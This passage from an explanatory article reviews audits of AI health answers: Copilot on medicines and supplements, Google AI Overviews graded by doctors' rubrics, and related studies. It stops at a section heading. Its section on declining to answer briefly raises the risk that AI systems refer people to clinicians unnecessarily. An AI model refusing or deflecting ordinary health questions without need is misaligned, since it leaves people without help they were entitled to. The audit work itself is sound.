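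Google's products raise similar concerns. Bhatia (2026), in *I've used Google Health for 2 months*, reviewed the app that replaced Fitbit's and complained that its AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. This is one reviewer's opinion, and KFF's poll showed that many people accept such privacy trade-offs.

Microsoft protects users partly by keeping Copilot Health conversations separate from the rest of Copilot. So a subscriber who has connected all their health records and then types the ibuprofen question into Bing will presumably get an answer that doesn't use those records. To use them in ordinary searches, Microsoft would have to weaken the separation that makes people willing to share them.

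### Declining to answer

Some questions depend on a fact that neither the reader nor any record can supply. For example, it may take an examination and a heart tracing to tell whether chest tightness comes from the heart. The engine should then tell the reader to call an ambulance instead of listing possible causes.

Declining is harder to justify for the liver question. A person who gets no Overview will probably open a page that lists the same ranges, and that page may not mention that a normal result can occur with serious disease. Heydari and colleagues similarly argue that simply referring people with symptoms to clinicians may not help with the delays that often lead them to ask an AI. They suggest that a future system could help people record symptoms, prepare questions and find care without claiming to diagnose them. They want researchers to test the safeguards for unnecessary referrals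 as well as false reassurance.

For liver tests, a search engine could similarly leave out the ranges and suggest questions for the reader to ask the doctor: which tests the laboratory ran, which ranges it uses, why the doctor ordered them, and whether a normal result means no more tests are needed.

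## Checking Copilot's answers on medicines and supplements

Chatbot answers about medicines are easier to check than answers on most health topics, because a reference text usually gives the right answer. Regulators approve the text of a medicine's leaflet, and publishers keep plain-language versions of it. An auditor can ask the chatbot a question and compare its answer with the reference text. Where no such text exists, graders need a rubric, a list of points that experts write in advance. Agnoli and colleagues used a rubric to judge AI Overviews.

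### Scoring an answer

The best-known test of this kind is the study of 500 Copilot answers that BMJ Group publicised in 2024. Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, took their reference answers from Drugs.com, a drug information website for patients and professionals. They split each reference answer into statements, meaning single medical claims. They did the same with the chatbot's answer, paired up the statements that covered the same point, and worked out two scores:

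- completeness = paired statements ÷ all statements in the reference answer
- accuracy = (true statements + half of the partly true ones) ÷ paired statements

Suppose the reference text makes five points about ibuprofen: take it with food, use the lowest dose that works, don't combine it with similar painkillers, avoid it in late pregnancy, and stop if you pass black stools. The chatbot gets the food and the dose right, warns about pregnancy but gives the wrong month, and adds that the tablets work best in the morning. The answer's completeness is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Its accuracy is 2.5 ÷ 3, or 83%, counting the pregnancy warning as half right and leaving out the claim about mornings.

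The claim about mornings does not lower the chatbot's scores, because the reference text has no statement to pair it with. Completeness also does not measure whether a paired statement is true, so an answer can be 100% complete and entirely wrong. An auditor has to read the two scores together and needs some other way to catch false claims that have no match in the reference text. This gap was one reason Andrikyan and colleagues also asked experts to judge some of the answers.

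### Ten questions about each of 50 drugs

The researchers, most of them at the university in Erlangen, Germany, picked the 50 drugs that US doctors prescribed most often to outpatients in 2020. They used patient questionnaires and safety guidelines to draw up ten questions that patients commonly ask, such as what a drug is for, how to take it, what its side effects are and who should avoid it. In April 2023 they asked Bing's chatbot these questions in English, using its default "balanced" mode and a connection that made them appear to be in New York. They chose Bing because Google's chatbot regularly refused medical questions at the time.

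| Measure | Median | Mean | Mean for the worst question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 100% | 76.7% | 22.7% (what to consider when taking the drug) |
| Accuracy | 100% | 88.7% | 73.0% (taking the drug with kidney failure) |

The perfect medians are weaker evidence than they seem, because at least half of the reference answers contained only one statement, and on those the chatbot could score only 0% or 100% for completeness. The low score for the question about what to consider when taking a drug is more informative, because a good reply has to cover many points and the chatbot gave about a fifth of them. Of the 484 answers that the researchers could score for accuracy, 126 (26%) contained something that didn't fully match Drugs.com, and 16 (3.3%) had no accurate match.

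Many errors came from misreading the question. When asked whether people with kidney failure can take hydrochlorothiazide, a water tablet, the chatbot discussed the drug as a treatment for kidney failure. When asked which drugs interact with a medicine, it said that some do, then listed diseases. It also contradicted itself about albuterol, an asthma medicine, by denying any interaction with alcohol and then describing the harm that combining them can do. Its answer about metformin and weak kidneys used outdated safety limits.

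Using Drugs.com as the reference is a weakness because it was also the site that the chatbot cited most, with 25.8% of its 2,435 citations, ahead of the Mayo Clinic with 13.1%. The accuracy score therefore partly measures how well Bing copied Drugs.com. It could not reveal a mistake that the two shared, and an answer based on another good site might lose points for a difference of emphasis. An auditor repeating the test should pick a reference that the chatbot doesn't rely on, or report separate scores for the answers that cite it.

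Andrikyan and colleagues also measured how hard the answers were to read, using the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text, and 61 to 70 is standard difficulty. Copilot's answers averaged 37.2, about the level of a college text. Its answers to the question about kidney failure were the hardest to read and the least accurate. But the formula uses only the lengths of words and sentences. "This tablet can raise blood sugar" scores 88, and "Hydrochlorothiazide can raise blood sugar" scores about −1, although a patient who takes the drug every day knows the word. The scores probably exaggerate the difficulty of any text that has to name medicines.

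### Where the 22% comes from

An accuracy score doesn't show whether a mistake matters, and even a true answer can do harm. When asked about simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, the chatbot replied that 295 drugs interact with it, some with life-threatening results. That answer could frighten a patient into stopping a useful medicine. So the researchers asked seven experts in medication safety how much harm would follow if a patient acted on an answer. Of the experts' ratings, 42% were for mild or moderate harm, 36% for no harm, and 22% for severe harm or death.

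The experts rated only 20 of the 500 answers, which were not a random sample. Three of the authors picked the 20 for their low accuracy, low completeness or possible risk to patients. Andrikyan and colleagues state this in the paper, and BMJ Group repeats it in the press release.

The 22% is also a share of ratings, not of answers. Seven experts each rated 20 answers, which makes 140 ratings, and 22% of 140 is about 31. If the experts had agreed perfectly, those would amount to between four and five answers. If they disagreed, the 31 ratings could be spread over all 20 answers, but at most seven answers could have received the worst rating from a majority of the experts.

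If the experts would have put a share *d* of the other 480 answers in the worst category, the share for all 500 is (0.22 × 20 + 480*d*) ÷ 500.

| Dangerous share of the 480 unrated answers | Dangerous answers among all 500 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 4 | 0.9% |
| 1% | about 9 | 1.8% |
| 5% | about 28 | 5.7% |
| 22% | 110 | 22% |

The share of all 500 answers that were dangerous is roughly 1% if no answer outside the 20 was dangerous, and 22% only if the 20 were typical, which is very unlikely given how they were chosen. The true figure is probably somewhat above 1%, because the chatbot made errors in 126 answers and the experts saw at most 20 of those. If 22% of the answers with errors were dangerous and all the others were harmless, about 28 of the 500 (0.22 × 126), or 5.5%, would be dangerous. That estimate is generous, but the true figure could be higher because an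 accurate answer can still omit a vital warning.

A random sample would have narrowed the range. If the experts had also rated 100 randomly chosen answers from the other 480 and found none dangerous, the share of dangerous answers would very likely be below 3% among the 480 and below 4% among all 500.

Much of the press coverage left out that the figures came from a selected set of 20 answers. According to Windows Central's *A new research paper suggests that Bing / Microsoft Copilot*, the chatbot's medical advice may be capable of causing severe harm "at least 22% of the time". The passage it quotes is nearly identical to the summary in *Don't ditch your human GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, on the science news site Scimex, but lacks the words that limit the figures to those 20 answers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 838* applies the 22% to Copilot's responses in general. The OECD's AI incident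 monitor also logged the study, as *Microsoft Copilot AI Provides Dangerous Medical Advice* (2024), although the researchers had measured possible harm and nobody had reported an injury.

### Harm "if followed"

The 22% refers to the severity of possible harm, regardless of its likelihood. In separate ratings of likelihood, the experts considered harm highly likely in 3%, moderately likely in 29%, and unlikely or absent in 68%. A missing warning about a rare but fatal reaction, for example, could reasonably get the worst rating for severity and a low one for likelihood.

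The ratings are also based on the assumption that the patient does what the answer suggests. No patients took part in the study, and people with a prescription have usually had instructions from a doctor and a label on the box, and may have spoken to a pharmacist. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of answers are dangerous, half of the people who read a dangerous answer would act on it, a pharmacist or leaflet stops half of those, and one in ten of the rest is seriously harmed. That makes 25 cases of serious harm per 100,000 questions, or 550 if 22% of answers are dangerous. Even the lower rate would be a serious matter for a service with millions of users, which is the researchers' own argument for caution.

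The ratings also do not compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise have read. That comparison requires an experiment with real users, such as the comparison of Copilot with Google search in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*.

### Supplement questions in three modes

Existing texts often don't answer questions about supplements, so someone has to construct an answer. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2025) asked Copilot whether each of the 30 best-selling supplements in Japan, from vitamin C to softshell turtle, was effective against cancer, diabetes, obesity, constipation, joint pain and high blood pressure. They asked these 180 questions in Japanese between July and September 2023, using all three response modes that Copilot then offered. The "creative" mode wrote longer and freer answers,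 "precise" wrote short and factual ones, and "balanced" wrote something in between.

Japan's National Institute of Health and Nutrition publishes reports that list studies on supplements, including animal experiments, but don't conclude whether the supplements work. Two physicians therefore wrote rules for using this evidence to rate supplements as "effective", "uncertain" or "ineffective", and sorted Copilot's 540 answers into the same categories.

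| Mode | "Effective" | "Uncertain" | "Ineffective" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 53 | 85 | 42 | 65 of 180 (36.1%) |
| Balanced | 86 | 54 | 40 | 57 of 180 (31.7%) |
| Precise | 81 | 55 | 44 | 57 of 180 (31.7%) |

Overall, 33.1% of the answers were correct, about what a person would score by picking one of the three verdicts at random. The physicians judged only three of the 180 pairings effective: turmeric and hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Copilot answered "effective" 220 times across the three modes, and at most nine of those answers could have been right. So in at least 211 of its 361 errors, Copilot called something effective without good evidence.

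The names of Copilot's modes were no guide to their accuracy. Copilot made far more claims of effectiveness in "precise" mode than in "creative" mode, but the differences in accuracy between the modes were not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that creative mode strayed further from the claims on web pages, which would help when the pages are wrong, but they did not test this.

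Copilot did best on cancer (49% correct) and worst on constipation (19%). The researchers think this is because companies in Japan rarely market supplements as cancer treatments, so there are fewer false claims for the software to find.

Liu and colleagues classed 72.7% of the 3,081 links in the answers as unverified. Blogs and other unregulated medical websites accounted for 61.4% of all links, and government websites for 1.5%. The "verified" group includes links to the products' manufacturers, and counting those as unverified would raise the unverified share to 80.5%. In about a tenth of the answers, at least one cited page did not support the claim attached to it. Only 48.5% of the answers advised the reader to consult a health professional.

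A few months earlier, Copilot had drawn heavily on Drugs.com and the Mayo Clinic to answer English questions about prescription drugs. An audit of one subject in one language is therefore weak evidence about other subjects or languages.

The web pages probably caused many of Copilot's errors. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Validity and reliability of ChatGPT's responses on dietary supplements in Japan*, put the same 180 questions to ChatGPT, using GPT-4, over the same months of 2023. It got 55.6% right and answered "effective" only 20 times. Copilot also ran on a version of GPT-4, so the biggest difference was presumably the search results, although Microsoft had also customised the model. This fits the finding by Fernández-Pichel and colleagues that bad passages can make a model's answers worse. More than half of ChatGPT's errors were answers of "uncertain" where the evidence pointed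 to "ineffective".

### Newer tests

Both Copilot studies tested 2023 versions of the product. Microsoft has since merged the three modes into one and replaced the model several times. In March 2026, Microsoft said it now gives more weight to credible health organizations in 50 countries, which its clinical team checks against principles from the US National Academy of Medicine. If that works, it should reduce the share of blogs in the answers about supplements, but nobody appears to have asked Copilot the supplement questions again.

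Two later tests covered medicines. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026), Sametinger, Maas and colleagues, from the same Erlangen group, asked Copilot and Google's Gemini four questions about each of 20 cancer drugs taken by mouth. They asked every question three times, in June 2024, and compared the answers with fact sheets that a clinic in Erlangen uses with its patients. Copilot averaged 92.7% for accuracy and 60.2% for completeness, and Gemini averaged 97.6% and 69.3%. Again, the chatbots' answers were mostly accurate but left out a good deal. The researchers did not ask experts to rate the harm.

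Their test also shows that a correct answer can be marked wrong when it is checked against a reference text from another country. The researchers again connected through New York, and one chatbot recommended keeping the drug trametinib in the fridge. The American label required that, but the European label allowed room temperature, so the answer lost points against a German fact sheet. The reference has to come from the country where the reader fills the prescription.

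The most recent test on medicines, *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues, 1 March 2025), used 76 questions that people in Thailand had posted on forums and social media. Pharmacists looked up the answers in professional references before they questioned the chatbots. The three products did not differ significantly, but only Copilot gave answers that missed the question completely. All three gave a high-risk answer in the pregnancy and breastfeeding category by failing to recommend contraception during treatment. When the pharmacists repeated some questions 1, 7 and 14 days later, the wrong answers stayed wrong, so a patient can't check an answer by asking again. Copilot cited Pantip, the Thai forum that had supplied 35 of the 76 questions.

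No published study appears to have tested Copilot on medicines or supplements since Microsoft gave it GPT-5 in August 2025. Researchers have tested it in 2026, but on other subjects. *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* covers the free version's answers about dental X-rays. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* covers advice on straightening teeth, and notes that Copilot did not disclose which model answered the researchers on 20 May 2026. The scores for medicines from 2023 to 2025 can't be used to judge the current product as either accurate or inaccurate.

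Repeating the drug test would be fairly cheap. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) provides a set of drug questions built from public records, including US Food and Drug Administration records, and uses language models to grade the answers. Human experts would still need to judge how dangerous the wrong answers are, preferably from a random sample.

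## Checking Google's AI Overviews against doctors' criteria

For many health questions, no leaflet gives a definitive answer. A parent whose child has bumped their head, for example, needs to know what to watch for, when to go to hospital and what not to do, and several quite different answers could be good. An auditor can still grade the answers against rubrics written by doctors. Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University in the United States did this with thousands of AI Overviews in an audit published in October 2026.

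### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

The questions and rubrics came from HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 realistic health conversations from OpenAI. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. One criterion gives 7 points to an answer that "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections". Another takes 8 points from an answer that recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

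An answer's score is the points it collects, divided by the most it could have collected. Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question:

| Criterion | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the risk depends on which blood pressure tablet the person takes | Accuracy | +7 |
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Accuracy | +5 |
| Tells people on water tablets to ask a pharmacist first | Completeness | +8 |
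| Says that ibuprofen is safe with all blood pressure tablets | Accuracy | −8 |

The maximum score is 20 points. An answer containing only the statement that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure gets 5 points, or 25%. Adding the claim that the drug is safe with all blood pressure tablets lowers the score to −3, or −15%.

The accuracy score uses only the accuracy criteria, which are worth 12 points here. The one-sentence answer gets 5 of the 12, or 42%, although everything in it is true. An answer can therefore get a low accuracy score for leaving out correct information, even if it contains no errors.

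### The questions and the searches

Agnoli and colleagues kept 3,611 of the 5,000 conversations, dropping those that were not in English, were too vague to answer, or asked for office work such as writing up a patient note. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent each question to Google word for word, with the location set to the United States. They saved the Overview, the pages it cited and the first five ordinary results that weren't videos, since earlier research suggests people rarely read further down.

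Google showed an Overview for 3,481 questions (96.4%), compared with 84% in the pregnancy audit of April 2025. The rate was probably higher in part because the HealthBench questions are long and written in full sentences, which makes an Overview more likely. Google says it tries to keep Overviews off dangerous topics, but it showed them for nearly all of these questions, including those about emergencies.

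The Overviews averaged 283 words. Of these Overviews, 327 (9.4%) cited nothing, and the rest cited an average of 8.5 pages. Agnoli and colleagues sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do. Overviews without citations made up 17.6% of the high-risk group and 6.4% of the low-risk group. Question length explains much of that gap. The questions that got uncited answers averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for the rest, and among short single questions the uncited share was 7.5% in the high-risk group and 4.3% in the low-risk group.

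### The sources beside the top five links

Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages that Google ranked in the top five for the same question. Agnoli and colleagues conclude that Overviews favor commercial health publishers over hospitals and government services. Each site's share supports that conclusion, but the counts qualify it somewhat.

| Site | Overview citations | Top-five links |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 2,965 (12.5%) | 1,748 (12.1%) |
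| Cleveland Clinic | 1,119 (4.7%) | 1,158 (8.0%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 929 (3.9%) | 839 (5.8%) |
| NHS (UK) | 364 (1.5%) | 442 (3.1%) |
| WebMD | 471 (2.0%) | 200 (1.4%) |
| Healthline | 416 (1.8%) | 181 (1.3%) |

The Overviews cited the Mayo Clinic more often than it appeared in the top five results, and the Cleveland Clinic almost as often. These sites have a smaller share of the citations mainly because Overviews cite more pages in total, and the extra citations go to a wider range of sites. WebMD and Healthline gained the most. The NHS appeared less often even in absolute numbers.

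The researchers also wrote a program that scored each page on six yes-or-no criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether the page names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses its funding. The cited pages did slightly worse on four of the six and about the same on the other two. The largest gap was in authority, or whether an identifiable expert or a recognized institution was responsible for the page. On average, 59% of the cited pages met this test, compared with 64% of the top five.

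By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that cited sites were more credible than the other links. Agnoli and colleagues attributed the difference to that study's cruder measure, which rated whole sites instead of pages. Xu and colleagues also compared the cited sites with every link on the first page, including social media, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the top five. Overviews may well cite pages that are better than the average first-page link but slightly worse than the top five.

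### Accuracy and completeness

A person would need months to check 3,474 usable Overviews against 41,180 criteria, so the researchers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decide whether each answer met each criterion. The number of answers varies from row to row because some rubrics lacked some types of criteria.

| Measure | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% of points |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of points |
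| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of points |
| Accuracy and completeness together | 3,460 | 39.3% of points |
| Awareness of the person's context | 2,401 | 32.3% of points |
| Quality of communication | 1,628 | 64.7% of points |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% of answers |
| Made a false or harmful claim that doctors had named | 2,065 | 22.2% of answers |
| Referred the person to care with suitable urgency | 413 | 94.9% of answers |

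AI Overviews lost about 46% of the available accuracy points, mostly by leaving out correct information. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost points (roughly 41 percentage points) and false or misleading statements for 11% (roughly 5). The 54.2% score therefore does not mean that Google's health answers are wrong almost half the time.

Completeness was far lower, at 21.6%. These criteria cover the steps, caveats and warning signs that a doctor would expect in an answer. The low score for context awareness fits the problem with the liver tests and the ibuprofen question, where the advice depends on facts the searcher didn't type.

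Overviews scored 76.7% on accuracy and completeness for questions whose rubrics had two or three criteria, but only 35.7% for those with eight or more. This drop comes at least partly from how the rubrics are built, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Overviews do worse on harder questions. The short rubrics consist largely of general criteria that HealthBench reuses across many conversations. Overviews met 91% of these reusable criteria, but only 43% of the ones doctors wrote for a particular question.

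### Why a general check misses errors

In the table, Overviews passed a general check for factual errors 93.4% of the time, yet 22.2% of them made a false or potentially harmful claim where doctors had named one to avoid.

The general check, one of HealthBench's reusable criteria, is whether the answer is free of factual errors, so the grader has to detect any error unaided. The specific criteria describe the error in advance. In one case, the doctors had warned against telling someone to have blood levels checked every two weeks, because the drug can become toxic within days. Advice to have regular blood tests sounds careful, so a grader without knowledge of the drug will probably miss the error. A grader given the doctors' warning only has to check whether the answer contains that advice.

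The two results come from different sets of questions, which might explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because 28% of the Overviews that passed the general check also made one of the claims the doctors had named.

22.2% of 2,065 is about 458 answers, or 13% of all the Overviews that the researchers graded. That is close to a minimum for the whole set, since the other answers may contain errors that no doctor thought to list. An answer counts toward the 13% whether it broke a criterion worth −2 or a more serious one worth −10, and Agnoli and colleagues do not report how many of the claims could have caused serious injury.

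### Emergencies and other kinds of question

The 94.9% for suitable referral comes from the emergency theme, one of seven in HealthBench. About 21 of the 413 answers failed to send the person to care with the right urgency. Overviews did much better here than on the mental health prompts in Common Sense Media's tests, where they offered a helpline or referral 58% of the time. Still, a service that handled a million emergency questions at the 94.9% rate would fail about 51,000 times.

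| Theme | Accuracy and completeness points | Answers with a false or harmful claim that doctors had named |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 62.0% | 13.0% |
| Responding under uncertainty | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Matching the reader's expertise | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| Giving the right depth | 36.3% | 35.4% |
| Health data tasks | 35.8% | 16.4% |
| Seeking missing context | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| Health in different countries | 19.5% | 18.3% |

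The emergency answers scored well mainly because they included advice to get help. Agnoli and colleagues counted emergencies and depth as high risk, and that group averaged 52.4%. When they removed every criterion about seeking care, the average fell to 35.9%. Overviews are therefore good at sending people to the emergency department but much weaker on other advice, such as what to do on the way.

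AI Overviews most often made errors that doctors had foreseen on questions that needed the right level of detail, where an oversimplified answer can leave out something the person needs to make a decision. About 57 of the 161 answers to these questions contained such an error. Overviews scored lowest for accuracy and completeness on questions about health in different countries. These questions call for advice that fits local guidelines, but the researchers always searched as if from the United States, which probably lowered the scores.

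The researchers defined the risk groups themselves, and one choice is debatable. They put questions with missing context in the low-risk group because they reasoned that a poor answer to one is usually generic and not immediately dangerous. But a generic answer about ibuprofen can be dangerous for someone with weak kidneys.

### Correcting the grounding rate

Agnoli and colleagues measured grounding with HallOumi, the classifier Oumi had used for the New York Times. They divided the Overviews into 24,060 statements, each a paragraph or a bullet point. About half (12,175) were factual, had a citation and could be checked. Another 20.8% were factual but had no citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements whose cited page the software could not open.

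HallOumi classified 5,735 of the 12,175 statements (47.1%) as supported by the cited pages. Because the classifier makes mistakes, two people checked 100 statements by hand.

| | People: supported | People: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| HallOumi: supported | 51 | 3 |
| HallOumi: not supported | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 67 | 33 |

HallOumi recognized 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1% sensitivity) and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9% specificity). It wrongly rejected 16 statements and wrongly accepted only 3, so it was too strict, and the 47.1% support figure is too low.

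Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and their solution works here too. Let *p* be the true share of supported statements. HallOumi passes 76.1% of those, and it also wrongly passes 9.1% of the others, so the share it passes is 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.471 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 ≈ 56.7%

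As a check, suppose 567 of 1,000 statements are truly supported. HallOumi would pass 76.1% of those, about 432, and wrongly pass 9.1% of the other 433, about 39, for a total of about 471.

The corrected figure accounts for HallOumi's errors, which 47.1% does not, but it is much less certain. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 45.3% to 68.6%, because the correction depends on only 100 statements, and its specificity on only 33. If HallOumi had wrongly passed six of those 33 instead of three, the estimate would be 50%. Only one person judged each statement, so the researchers could not measure how often two people would agree.

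The 56.7% leaves out factual statements without a citation. Of all 17,171 factual statements, about 6,900, or 40%, had a citation that supported them.

### Why the other study found only 11% unsupported

By this estimate, 43% of the cited statements lacked support, about four times the 11% that Xu and colleagues found across all subjects. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that the two teams used different software.

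The teams also counted support differently. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for the statement in question, while Xu and colleagues accepted any page that the Overview cited. If a bullet point about kidney damage links to a page that mentions only blood pressure, and the kidney warning is on a page cited two bullets later, the claim is unsupported in the first study but supported in the second. The stricter count better reflects what readers find when they click the link next to a sentence, while the looser one better shows whether the model invented the claim.

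The software that Xu and colleagues used made only two mistakes in its hand-checked sample, both too generous, whereas HallOumi's mistakes were usually too strict. The 11% also doesn't cover advice, which makes up a large part of most health answers. Neither figure is wrong, but the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of health questions.

### Why accuracy was unrelated to grounding

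Overviews that stuck to their sources did not score better on the doctors' criteria. The correlation between an Overview's grounding and its score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 320 Overviews that cited nothing averaged 40.4% and those with citations averaged 39.2%, a difference well within chance.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or depart from medical consensus, so an answer can follow them closely and still lose points. The Gemini model may also write mostly from its training and draw little on the pages it retrieved, or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. The audit doesn't show which of these explanations holds. Finding out would require asking the model the same questions with and without its search results.

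Another, simpler reason is that grounding is measured only on the sentences in an answer, while most of the lost points, even for accuracy, were for missing sentences. An Overview containing only "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", with a good link, is perfectly grounded but still misses most of its points. The grounding rate is also imprecise for any single answer, because it is based on about four statements, some of which HallOumi misjudged. Such noise hides a weak relationship. Among short single questions, which are closer to real searches, the correlation was 0.06, statistically significant but tiny.

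So for an operator, better citations alone probably won't produce answers that doctors would score higher. A reader who follows every link can catch unsupported sentences but has no way to notice what the answer left out.

### Long questions, short answers and automated graders

The median question had 31 words and the longest 899. Some people type that much into AI Mode, but few type it into an ordinary search box. About two fifths of the questions were conversations with several messages. Agnoli and colleagues joined the person's messages and left out the chatbot's replies, so Google could receive something like "I have a headache | yes, since Tuesday" without the question that the second part answers.

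The researchers repeated the main analyses on 1,714 single questions of at most 44 words. The score for accuracy and completeness hardly changed (39.6% against 39.3%), and HallOumi's support rate rose from 47.1% to 49.9%, so question length alone probably does not explain the poor results. But a 40-word question is still very different from a search like "ibuprofen blood pressure", and the repeated analyses did not cover the false or harmful claims or the emergency referrals.

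OpenAI designed the rubrics for chatbot replies, which tend to be longer than Overviews, and a 283-word summary can't cover everything on a list of 12 or more points. Longer Overviews did score higher, though the correlation was weak (0.14). Marking Overviews down for brevity is unfair when comparing Google with a chatbot that may write 600 words, but fair when measuring what a reader has learned by the end of the Overview, because the reader misses an omitted warning whatever the reason for the omission. Even so, Overviews scored slightly higher for accuracy than the models in HealthBench's original tests, though those models are considerably older than the Gemini model behind the Overviews. Overviews scored lower on completeness than the best of those older models.

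The automated grader is harder to assess. On a sample of answers that doctors had also graded, GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors slightly better (0.707, where 1 is perfect) than the doctors agreed with one another (0.681). This supports using the grader, but it also raises doubts about the method, because doctors evidently disagree a good deal on whether an answer meets a criterion. The sample covered only the 34 reusable criteria, whereas about 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and those decided most of the scores. Both the rubrics and the grader come from OpenAI, a competitor of Google, and Agnoli and colleagues did not repeat the grading with another company's model.

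The researchers ran their searches over three days, two months before Google began using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions in Overviews. The results may already be too harsh, and only repeating the study would show by how much. This should be fairly easy, because they have published their data and software.

A more serious gap is that nobody graded the top five links against the same rubrics. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to switch Overviews off for complex or risky questions. That would help readers only if the links informed them better, and most single web pages would also miss many of the points on a 12-point list. The audit shows that the linked pages are slightly better documented than the cited ones, but not whether they would leave readers better informed.

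### Five chatbots and questions designed to mislead

The often-quoted 2026 figure that chatbots give problematic answers to half of all medical questions comes from a test by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in the journal BMJ Open. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes the test. In February 2025, they asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

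According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, two experts in each subject rated the answers and found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were replies to open-ended questions, such as which supplements are best for overall health. Such questions tend to be answered with lists, and each added item increases the chance of an error.

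Fewer than half of ordinary health answers may be bad, because Tiller and colleagues picked subjects where misinformation is common and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards it. They acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the problem. The chatbots were also old. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists ChatGPT 3.5, a model from November 2022, among the versions tested. The researchers also describe chatbots that answer from training by default, without looking anything up, so the result is weak evidence about a product that searches the web first.

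BMJ Group's press release seems to be wrong that 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic. That would leave only 20 highly problematic answers among the other four chatbots combined, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that answer quality did not differ significantly among the five. The 29 probably includes somewhat problematic answers too.

The closest figure in the Overviews audit is 22.2%, but it can't be ranked against the BMJ Open figure because the two studies measured different things. Experts in the BMJ Open test judged whether a whole answer could mislead someone, while the audit used GPT-4.1 to check for particular claims that doctors had listed. Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers of the five chatbots in the BMJ Open test, but that test covered the Gemini chatbot in early 2025, not AI Overviews.

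### Severe harm in doctors' own cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also used rubrics, but for questions that doctors ask. They started from 100 cases in which a general doctor wrote to a specialist at Stanford Health Care for advice. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug. They rated the harm of taking inappropriate actions and of omitting necessary ones. An error counted as severe only if all three raters of that action called it severe.

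The researchers ran the cases through 20 well-known language models, which answered without a search engine, and four clinical tools that first search medical articles and guidelines. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The result for the clinical tools suggests that retrieval can help a great deal when the sources are good, though the companies have also tailored these tools for medical advice in other ways. This result doesn't carry over to Overviews, which draw on the open web. People using Overviews also may not know which facts matter, while the doctors' cases included a medical history.

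Omissions were the most common problem in both studies, even though the questions, graders and users differed. This is partly due to the method. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Any long rubric will also produce many omissions, because a short answer can leave out far more things than it can get wrong.

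They also included two comparisons that the Overviews audit lacks. The first was a doctor who did nothing, for whom the potential for severe harm was 37%, worse than with any of the models. The second was a group of 101 general doctors who were given the same cases. Those who used ordinary references without AI scored lower than those with access to a chatbot, and even the doctors with a chatbot scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. A rubric that gives software low scores can score doctors just as low. The equivalent test for Overviews would be to grade what a person could learn from opening the first link or two, and to have doctors rate how severe each error is.

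## What people do after reading the answer

Auditors such as Agnoli and colleagues grade the text of answers without involving readers. The effect on a person also depends on whether they read the answer, believe it and act on it, and on what they would have done without it. For example, a wrong answer about ibuprofen does no harm to someone who follows the leaflet in the box instead. If the correct advice depends on which kind of blood pressure tablet a reader takes, it is little use to someone who doesn't know. Measuring the effect therefore requires real readers and, ideally, a similar group who never saw the answer.

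### Clicks after a summary

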